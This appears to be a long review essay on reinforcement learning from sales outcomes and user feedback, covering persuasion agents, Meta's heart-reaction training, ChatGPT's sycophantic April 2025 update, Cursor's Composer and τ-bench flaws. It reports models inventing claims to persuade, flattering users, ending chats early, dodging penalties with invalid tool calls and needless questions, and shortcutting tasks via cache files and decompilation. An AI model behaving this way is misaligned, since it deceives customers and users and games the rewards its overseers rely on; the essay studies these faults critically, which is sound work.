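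Most of the extra agreements may have come from getting more managers to respond. Dividing task success by the response rate gives 41% for the old system and 43% for REPO, so the agent was hardly more successful once a manager had responded. This calculation is rough, because one call can include several price requests and the extra managers who responded may have been harder to persuade. But it suggests that a better opening line for the old system might have produced much of the gain.

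The A/B test did not include a prompted language model. Zeng and colleagues say the other trained versions didn't meet the requirements for launch. The test also didn't measure whether the hotels gained bookings by lowering their prices, which would matter to managers deciding whether to take another call.

ByteDance's live test had a similarly weak baseline, a scripted system. Over 14 days, the new agent raised conversion by 16.53% overall and by 30.09% among people who answered the phone. In a separate comparison with human callers, the agent's conversion rate was about 89% of theirs, but its increase over making no call was only 60% of theirs. These figures imply that people who received no call converted at nearly three quarters of the rate of those called by a human, so a company that credited the agent with every sale after a call would greatly overstate its value.

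### Deception as a side effect

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it less honest. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, chose between them. The models were trained with two methods, neither of which is PPO or GRPO. The simpler one, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate its winning pitches. Text feedback also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

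The researchers compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products. The sales gain below is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch misrepresented the product.

| Model and method | Sales gain | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
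| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different runs. The sales gain is from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misleading pitches rose by only 5.7% in relative terms. The 14.0% rise is from Llama with text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which is less than the typical variation between repeated judgements of the original model's pitches.

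The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Misleading pitches increased in all four runs, and again in four runs with a second simulated audience. In one of the latter runs, the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description mentioned no such material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not catch this.

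Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used GRPO to train two small Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in historical London trials. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, and the model had three turns to convince a simulated juror. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a sceptical juror, 100 training steps raised the smaller model's average change from 0.49 to 0.86, but the number of invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, a task they had not trained on.

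Instructions in the prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% to 14% before training, but the effect faded as GRPO continued to reward persuasion. Models taught to recognise invented claims became almost perfect at spotting them but still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

Wei and colleagues got better results with a direct penalty, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of bad tactic that appeared in a trial. This cut the number of types used by more than half, and by up to 72% when the models had first imitated clean examples from GPT-5.4 mini. The penalty also limited the gains in persuasion. Without those examples, the change in belief grew by only 26% to 27%, compared with about 75% for the smaller model without the penalty and with a simpler prompt.

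The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it counts each tactic only once per trial, so invented claims after the first add no further penalty. The same model also played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the bad tactics afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from tactics that this model fails to recognise.

### Would Fliggy's checks catch it?

Fliggy's guardrails cover wrong prices, unauthorised promises and requests outside the agent's job. The published instructions also tell the agent not to make things up, and state that it knows only the target and current prices. But the judge's published rubric has no deduction for false claims about the market.

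This gap matters because Fliggy's reward model was trained on replies that make such claims. In one preferred example, the negotiator tells a manager that nearby hotels are lowering their prices. After training, the agent told a hotel for video gamers that several nearby competitors had already cut their prices. Zeng and colleagues present this line as better than the human-written answer. The claim may have been true, but the published instructions contain nothing the agent could have based it on.

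The checks therefore address a different problem from the one El and Zou measured. Fliggy could partly address that problem by giving the agent real data on local prices and deducting points for any market claim the data don't support, as T-Tech's support agent lost reward for unsupported answers. Without a count of false claims on live calls, it is impossible to tell whether REPO made the agent more or less honest.

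Customers may not be able to protect themselves well against persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot tried to steer them towards one. When the products carried a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still did, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How far to trust simulated buyers

Simulated buyers make it cheap to practise selling, but which seller does best can depend on the simulator. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prompted models on SalesLLM, a benchmark of 1,805 sales scenarios in Chinese and English. The researchers ran the scenarios with two simulated buyers, GPT-4o and a smaller model called CustomerLM, which they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations.

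Scores from the two buyers, GPT-4o and CustomerLM, had a correlation of 0.57 in Chinese but only 0.24 in English, where one set of scores explains about 6% of the variation in the other. In Chinese, the small model GLM-4-9B ranked in the middle with GPT-4o but first with CustomerLM.

GPT-4o was easier to persuade and stayed polite under pressure. In one conversation, a customer asked for time to think, and the sales agent offered a limited-time discount and warned about scarcity. CustomerLM went from politely putting the agent off to refusing outright, whereas GPT-4o tends to tolerate such pressure. An agent trained against GPT-4o could learn to be pushy because it might never lose a sale that way.

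CustomerLM probably plays a customer more realistically than GPT-4o does, but it still slipped into the salesperson's role in 8.8% of its turns, compared with 17.44% for GPT-4o. The benchmark's scores correlate closely with human ratings (0.86), which shows that the scoring is sensible. But the people rated the same simulated conversations, so the agreement doesn't show that a real customer would have bought anything. Su and colleagues also saw agents break their instructions by inventing discounts to close a sale.

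El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated win rate of 55.9%. Simulated customers can therefore be good at predicting which of two short pitches people prefer, but it is harder to predict how someone will react to several turns of pressure or whether they will pay.

### A 43.2% gain with little detail

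*SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor M, 2025) reports a much larger effect on real sales. The system estimates the probability of a sale after each turn and advises a human salesperson, rather than talking to customers itself. It was rewarded for the accuracy of that estimate and trained on 1.2 million conversations written by GPT-4o. The paper doesn't name the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In a 90-day trial, 217 salespeople were randomly assigned to work with or without the advice. Over 12,433 conversations, the conversion rate was 43.2% higher with the advice. The paper's only author works for the company that makes the system. The paper doesn't report the size of each group, the original conversion rate, the definition of a conversion or any measure of uncertainty. The control group used ordinary sales tools, so the trial can't show whether a prompted language model would have given equally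 good advice.

Without the conversion rate, we can't tell how reliable the result is. Suppose the groups were equal in size and salespeople differed moderately in skill (a correlation of 0.05 between conversations by the same person). An increase in conversion from 10% to 14.3% would then be nearly four standard errors, which is strong evidence that the advice helped. An increase from 2% to 2.9% is about the same relative gain, but it would be only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be luck.

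### Javo: a large trial run by the vendor

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives far more detail about Javo, a sales agent for websites. Its training started from Qwen3-32B and used SFT on real commercial conversations, followed by preference optimisation. The preferred replies came before progress towards a sale, and the others came before the customer stalled or left. Javo learned from these fixed records rather than from rewards for conversations it attempted itself, so the trial is not evidence about PPO or GRPO.

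From May to September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent running on GPT-5.2 or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, visitors could also be assigned to human staff. The two AI agents had the same tools, chat window and basic prompt, but GPT-5.2 also got sales instructions that a professional trainer had spent 14 hours writing. This baseline was much better prompted than the one in Fliggy's A/B test, though the trial did not use automatic prompt optimisation. Tannenbaum chose GPT-5.2 because it scored highest among the available frontier models on SalesLLM in English with CustomerLM as the buyer. Those rankings depend heavily on the buyer, so another model might have sold more to real people.

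Among visitors who sent at least one message, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2 (95% interval 16.9 to 26.3). This comparison could be misleading because random assignment makes the two agents' visitors comparable overall, but those who chose to chat may still differ. If one agent's greeting attracted more people who were already close to buying, that agent would appear to sell better even if it persuaded no one.

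Here both AI agents used the same greeting, and visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything. Engagement was almost equal, at 8.07% and 8.06%. If the system worked as described, the comparison between the two agents is fair. The comparison with human staff is weaker, because only 5.80% of visitors engaged with them. Javo and the staff converted almost the same share of engaged visitors, 11.26% and 11.20%, but the two groups of visitors may have differed.

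The revenue figures are harder to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2, which implies that adding the GPT-5.2 agent lowered revenue by about 6%. Visitors who never chatted saw the same site with either agent, so the difference between the agents should come entirely from those who did. The trial's planning assumptions imply that visitors who chat make about 29% of purchases, so a 21.6% rise in their conversion rate would raise total revenue by only about 6%. To reach 16.9%, their orders would also have to be about 30% larger with Javo. The way the estimates average across sites could explain part of the gap, but the gap still needs an explanation.

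An outside check of the trial would be valuable. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that runs Javo. He states that the trial had no independent statistical review or public registration, and many of the websites came from his own network of clients and agencies.

In the trial, reviewers who didn't know which agent they were reading found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. Javo's training included 34,000 examples of respecting limits, such as not offering discounts the site didn't allow. A version trained without them scored slightly higher on SalesLLM (7.13 vs. 7.01), but its score on τ-bench, a test that includes following a shop's rules, fell from 73% to 58%. A team that chose its agent by the simulated sales score would have picked the version that was worse at following the rules.

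## Rewards taken from users' reactions: a chat assistant, ChatGPT and Cursor

Simulated buyers and language-model judges only approximate what real people think. A company with enough traffic can instead reward its model based on what users do, such as leaving a heart, pressing a thumbs-up button or keeping code. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have each trained deployed models this way and described what went wrong.

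None of the three companies reports using PPO to train on users' reactions. Meta trained its model to imitate the best of several replies, OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm, and Cursor uses policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. The faults came mainly from the rewards, so training with PPO would probably have produced them too.

### Rewarding hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the chatbot to earn more of these reactions.

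The team chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they got on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, in which case earning extra hearts won't bring anyone back.

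Users leave a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, so the team built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had one. The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, learned from this set to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Given two later replies, one with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the reply, since a user who has just written "thank you" might leave a heart on almost any polite answer.

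The reward model was also good at comparing whole versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues used it to score ten past versions on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version had produced in an A/B test. None of those versions had trained directly on hearts, so this result couldn't show whether the predictions would stay accurate for a model trained to maximise the score.

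Training started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model wrote four replies to each prompt and was trained, with a KL penalty, to imitate the one a reward model scored highest. The team used separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

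### The three-arm test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from real users, compared with baseline | – | +9.73% | +28% |
| Average score from the hearts reward model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
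| Unsafe replies to risky prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version earned about 97 extra hearts per million replies and the aggressive version about 280. The published 95% intervals correspond to relative gains of roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions, and one user can send many prompts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The aggressive version's gain would still be statistically significant, but the moderate version's might not be. Its p-value is 0.034, and about 17% more variance would raise that above the usual threshold of 0.05.

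The moderate and aggressive versions drew more hearts but were less helpful, by 4% and 16% respectively according to Han and colleagues. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which means a person would be expected to prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

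The reward model's scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the number of real hearts. So it still predicted hearts fairly well after a model had trained against it, and the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured didn't occur between predicted and real hearts. The problem was the behaviour that users rewarded with hearts.

### Needless goodbyes

The aggressive version began ending conversations before users had finished. Models trained on Love reactions sometimes answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

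The reason is that people often leave a heart as they sign off. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. Choosing the best of four replies amplifies this pattern quickly. The baseline says "bye" in 0.72% of its replies, so nearly 3% of groups of four contain at least one goodbye. If a reply with a goodbye were always chosen from those groups, one round of training the model to imitate the chosen replies could roughly quadruple the frequency of goodbyes, and further rounds would raise it again. The KL penalty and the helpfulness training probably limited the increase.

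The aggressive version's additional goodbyes account for few of its 280 extra hearts per million. If a reply with "bye" gets a heart twice as often as the average reply, they would account for about 21. The true number is probably higher, because counting one word misses other ways of closing a conversation. But most of the gain seems to have come from a warmer and more cheerful tone, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

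Tone is also one of the easiest things to change with a prompt. The baseline in this test had the same training except for the hearts, and none of the versions had an instruction to be warmer. Such an instruction might have produced many of the same heart reactions, perhaps without the goodbyes.

Hearts, the A/B test's main metric, went up, so Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies and then counting how often "bye" appeared. In their set-up, replies to the prompts for the hearts reward model got no helpfulness score, so a goodbye could get a high reward from its predicted hearts alone. They suggest counting the hearts score only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

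The published results for the test don't include retention. Even if hearts cause people to return as much as the earlier correlation suggests, raising the share of replies with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Willison (2025) quotes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT about a plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan genius and advised investing $30,000. More seriously, OpenAI also saw the model validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

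OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model handled memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

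Changes that pass their own tests can fail in combination. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.5 higher.

| Weights | Honest reply's lead |
|---|---|
| Main signal 1.0 | +0.30 |
| Main signal 0.8, one new signal 0.2 | +0.14 |
| Main signal 0.6, both new signals 0.2 each | −0.02 |

With either new signal alone, training still favours honesty. With both, it favours flattery.

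The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with that signal removed, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own business plan has a reason to like hearing that it is brilliant, while a paid labeller reading a stranger's plan does not.

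### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's release process at the time included automated offline evaluations, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts and a small A/B test. The A/B test tracked thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were concerned more with tone and style than with flattery. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users.

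The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. So the update did well on return visits as well as on immediate ratings.

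By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation) to limit the harm. This was the fastest way to counteract some of the effects of training, but OpenAI still had to replace the weights. It began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, and moving all the traffic back took about a day.

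OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release checks. It said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with a list of known limitations.

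Later in 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment. It didn't publish the new weights or a trial of the new measures, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the changes made.

Later reporting suggests that the problem was wider than the April update, so restoring the previous version could remove only part of it. The Decoder reports that the Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalised and three of whom died. These cases can't all be blamed on that update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, dates one of the first warning signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that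 ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

### Cursor: learning when to suggest an edit

Programmers give Cursor a less emotional kind of feedback, since they either keep the code it writes or throw it away. Cursor first trained on such reactions for Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

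$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The trained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the gain was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the previous model's suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%.

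A separate filter that hides suggestions users are unlikely to accept is a simpler way to get a similar effect. GitHub Copilot used one in 2022, and it needs no change to the model that writes the code. Cursor preferred to train the Tab model itself but didn't report comparing the two approaches.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's agent. It reads and edits files, runs commands and answers questions about code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on live use in a repeating cycle:

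1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor turns their responses into rewards.
2. Cursor uses these rewards to update all of the model's weights.
3. The new version runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because of how policy gradients work. The basic formula for the direction of an update is

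$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the reward for an action, and the average runs over actions taken by the current policy. After an update, the old data come from a policy that no longer exists. PPO's probability ratio can correct for a small mismatch, but the correction gets less reliable as the policy moves on. Cursor keeps the mismatch small by collecting new data from each version. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, because users' reactions are a noisy signal.

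Cursor reported these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

Every measure improved, but the size of the improvements is hard to judge because Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or any margins of error, or say whether the changes are relative. If they are, and users previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up after 10% of replies, for example, the rate would have fallen to about 9.7%, or three fewer per thousand replies. The results support the claim that live training improved Composer slightly. But the comparison didn't include a version with a rewritten prompt, so it doesn't show that Cursor needed to change the weights to get the improvement.

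### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Training made failures with valid calls less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, which therefore made up a growing share of failures. Cursor fixed this by treating examples with invalid calls as negative examples.

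Composer then learned a less obvious way to avoid penalties, which was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful because requests can be ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking more. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem by monitoring the rate of edits, which they say would have dropped sharply if they hadn't intervened. They changed the reward to stabilise the rate but don't give the new formula.

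Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects, and −0.5 for a needless question, and that it has a 30% chance of success on a hard request. These reward values are invented.

| What the agent does | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the edit | −0.4 on average | −0.4 on average |
| Makes a broken tool call | example discarded | −1 |
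| Asks a needless question | 0 | −0.5 |

Attempting the work is the worst choice before the fixes and the best one afterwards. The penalty for asking questions must be small enough that the agent still asks useful ones. With a penalty of 0.5, asking has a higher expected reward than attempting the work when the chance of success is below 25%, but with a penalty of 1 it never would.

The needless questions could also have improved Cursor's A/B results. Suppose users make 100 requests, 70 easy and 30 hard, and keep 90% of the edits for easy requests and 50% of those for hard ones.

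| Agent | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every request | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| Asks a question on 20 hard requests | 80 | 68 | 85% |

The second agent does less useful work, but a higher share of its edits stay in the codebase. Cursor corrected this fault, and there is no sign that it explains the gains reported for Composer 1.5. The example shows why a company should track the number of edits kept per request as well as the share.

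Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training than in simulated training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint helps engineers find the fault. This is convincing for broken code, which programmers notice, but less so for faults that users enjoy, as many did GPT-4o's flattery. The broken tool calls also involved a fault in the data pipeline, which discarded the examples in which the agent had failed users.

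### What Cursor added in simulation

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that, like LOOP, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The reward covers correctness, code quality and communication, with penalties for poor tool calls such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team watched for odd habits during the run, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to discourage some of them.

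Cursor also tests Composer for behaviour that its main score could miss. Separate evaluations check how it handles ambiguous prompts, whether it edits code when the user only asked a question, and how it reacts to an interruption. An agent that asks too many clarifying questions should do badly on the first of these, and one that never hesitates should do badly on the second.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model it started from, and 63.9% for prompted GPT-5.4. The gain over Kimi reflects both reinforcement learning and the extra training on code that came before it. CursorBench's tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. During reinforcement learning, the average score rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeded. This differs from the sharpening that GRPO produced in *DeepSeekMath* and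 ThinkingBox, perhaps because Cursor trained on far more varied tasks.

Training on simulated tasks also led to reward hacking in the next version. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. The tests presumably passed, so the reward didn't reflect the problem. Cursor found these shortcuts by using monitoring agents to inspect the attempts.

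Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 with short written hints about individual mistakes. For example, if the agent called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point, then trained the model to act as if the reminder were there even when it wasn't. This method targets individual bad calls, which hardly affect the final reward in a long attempt.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that by mid-2026 Composer 2.5 had scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and GPT-5.5 (65), which ran at high effort in their makers' own tools. A task cost $0.44 with Composer's fast mode and $4.14 with Opus at its highest setting. As with ThinkingBox, training a model for one kind of work brought it close to the best general models at the time, and here it was also much cheaper to run. The score reflects all of Composer's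 training, so it is weak evidence of how much the live feedback contributed. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### When the A/B test repeats the reward

Random assignment makes an A/B test reliable evidence that one version caused more of some reaction than another. It can't make that reaction a good measure of what the company wants. Suppose a change in the measured reaction, $\Delta m$, has two parts:

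$$\Delta m = \Delta v + \Delta g$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in real value to users, and $\Delta g$ is the change from everything else that affects the reaction, such as flattery or a well-timed goodbye. A rise of 5 points could mean that value rose by 6 and the rest fell by 1, or that value fell by 2 and the rest rose by 7. Testing on more users gives a more precise estimate of the total but doesn't separate $\Delta v$ from $\Delta g$.

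This matters much more when the reaction was also the reward. If a company changes its software for some other reason, an increase in thumbs-up ratings is fairly good evidence that users are better off. But a model trained on those ratings learns to raise them in whichever way is easier, and pleasing a user is often easier than being right. An increase then confirms that the training raised the ratings, but it is weaker evidence that users are better off. Meta's trial of AdLlama had the same limitation, since clicks were both the source of the reward and the main result.

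T-Tech's trial shows the advantage of testing an agent on a measure that isn't part of its reward. The judge preferred T-Tech's operator-style agent, but the agent did worse on automation in the live test.

Short tests can also miss problems that appear later. A user may press the thumbs-up button on a flattering assistant's bad advice and take weeks to find out that it was bad. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, when users may not yet know that the code is hard to maintain. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to improve as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

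### Measures from outside the reward

The next table compares measures a company could add, based on what happened in the three cases and on estimates for measures that nobody reported.

| Measure | Needless goodbyes | Flattery | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewarded reaction | looked good | looked good | would probably look good |
| Users returning in later weeks | might fall | short-term returns looked good | might fall |
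| Users having to ask again | would probably rise | little change | would probably rise |
| Count of a specific behaviour | confirmed the fault | needs a test for flattery | revealed the fault |
| Expert review | revealed the fault | raised doubts | would probably reveal it |

Retention takes longer to measure than a heart reaction and is harder to influence, but it can also mislead. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT, and the flattering update did well on return visits. In research on the emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI found that people who used it for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. This correlation may arise because people in difficulty turn to a chatbot more, but it is reason enough not to treat heavier use as proof of benefit. A company that releases only the versions that bring users back most often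 is optimising for return visits, even if it never includes them in a reward.

Measuring retention also takes many users. If half of users normally return, a test needs about 39,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point. With 2,000 per version, the fall would have to be about 4.4 points to give the same chance of detection. A smaller company can keep a random group on the old version for several months, which gives slow effects time to appear, but the test still needs many users.

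T-Tech tracked repeat contacts for its support agent. This measure suits any agent meant to finish a job, but means very little for a companion chatbot. It has to count only repeat contacts about the same problem, because a programmer who returns with a new task may be satisfied.

Expert review is the most general check, because reviewers can notice a fault that nobody thought to count. A reviewer needs to read only 150 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a new fault that affects 2% of them. Reviewers should compare replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and their ratings should not be used in the reward. Once they identify a fault, a program can count it across all the traffic, as Meta did with "bye".

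The reviewers also need the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's testers noticed something was wrong with the April update, but the company's process allowed a favourable A/B test to outweigh their concerns.

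## What a fixed benchmark counts as success: the case of τ-bench

Live tests are slow and need real customers, so teams usually first compare versions of an agent on a fixed set of simulated tasks. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the best-known set, τ-bench, in June 2024. It has 115 tasks set at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In each task, the agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing records. A simulated user gets private instructions, for example to downgrade five business-class bookings to economy and ask how much money this saves. After the conversation, a program computes

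$$\text{reward} = D \times M$$

where $D$ is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and $M$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. Otherwise they are 0. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard from a service that connects customers to many model providers, includes an attempt at this task by GPT-4o-mini. The agent made all five changes correctly but reported a saving of $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it scored 0. An agent that gave the saving to the cent, as $23,552.50, would also score 0, because the program searches for "23553".

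*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own, so the agent has to guide them through some of the steps. Agents did significantly worse at this than when they could do everything themselves. The benchmark also includes a program that builds new tasks from small components.

Researchers use τ-bench widely. *MUA-RL* (2025) and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) both train agents with reinforcement learning and test them on it. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, calls it the "de facto standard" in *τ³-Bench*, its announcement of the latest version, though it has an interest in saying so. The benchmark combines conversation, tools and company policy in one task. Its check for success needs no human judge, so it can also serve as a verifiable reward.

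On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline leaderboard with 80.0%. Another 38 of the 141 entries were within five points of it, and scores often varied by two or three points between runs, so the ranking near the top means little. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 75.8% and cost less than a cent per task, compared with 39 cents for GPT-5.1.

Sierra's newer banking tasks are harder and require the agent to search 698 company documents. When Sierra released them in March 2026, the best model succeeded on about 25%. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has since measured a 51.3% success rate for Qwen3.8 Max.

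### The agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that always returned an empty response. It passed 38% of the original airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent running on GPT-4o.

In those 38% of tasks (19 of the 50), the customer asks for something that company policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is unchanged. An agent that never reads the request also leaves the database unchanged. Only 6% of the online shop tasks have this problem.

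The text search has a similar weakness. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, an agent could pass by printing the entire database, because the required text would be somewhere in it.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. An agent should be able to pass a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and a pass should mean that the agent completed the task. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated the first requirement and seven violated the second.

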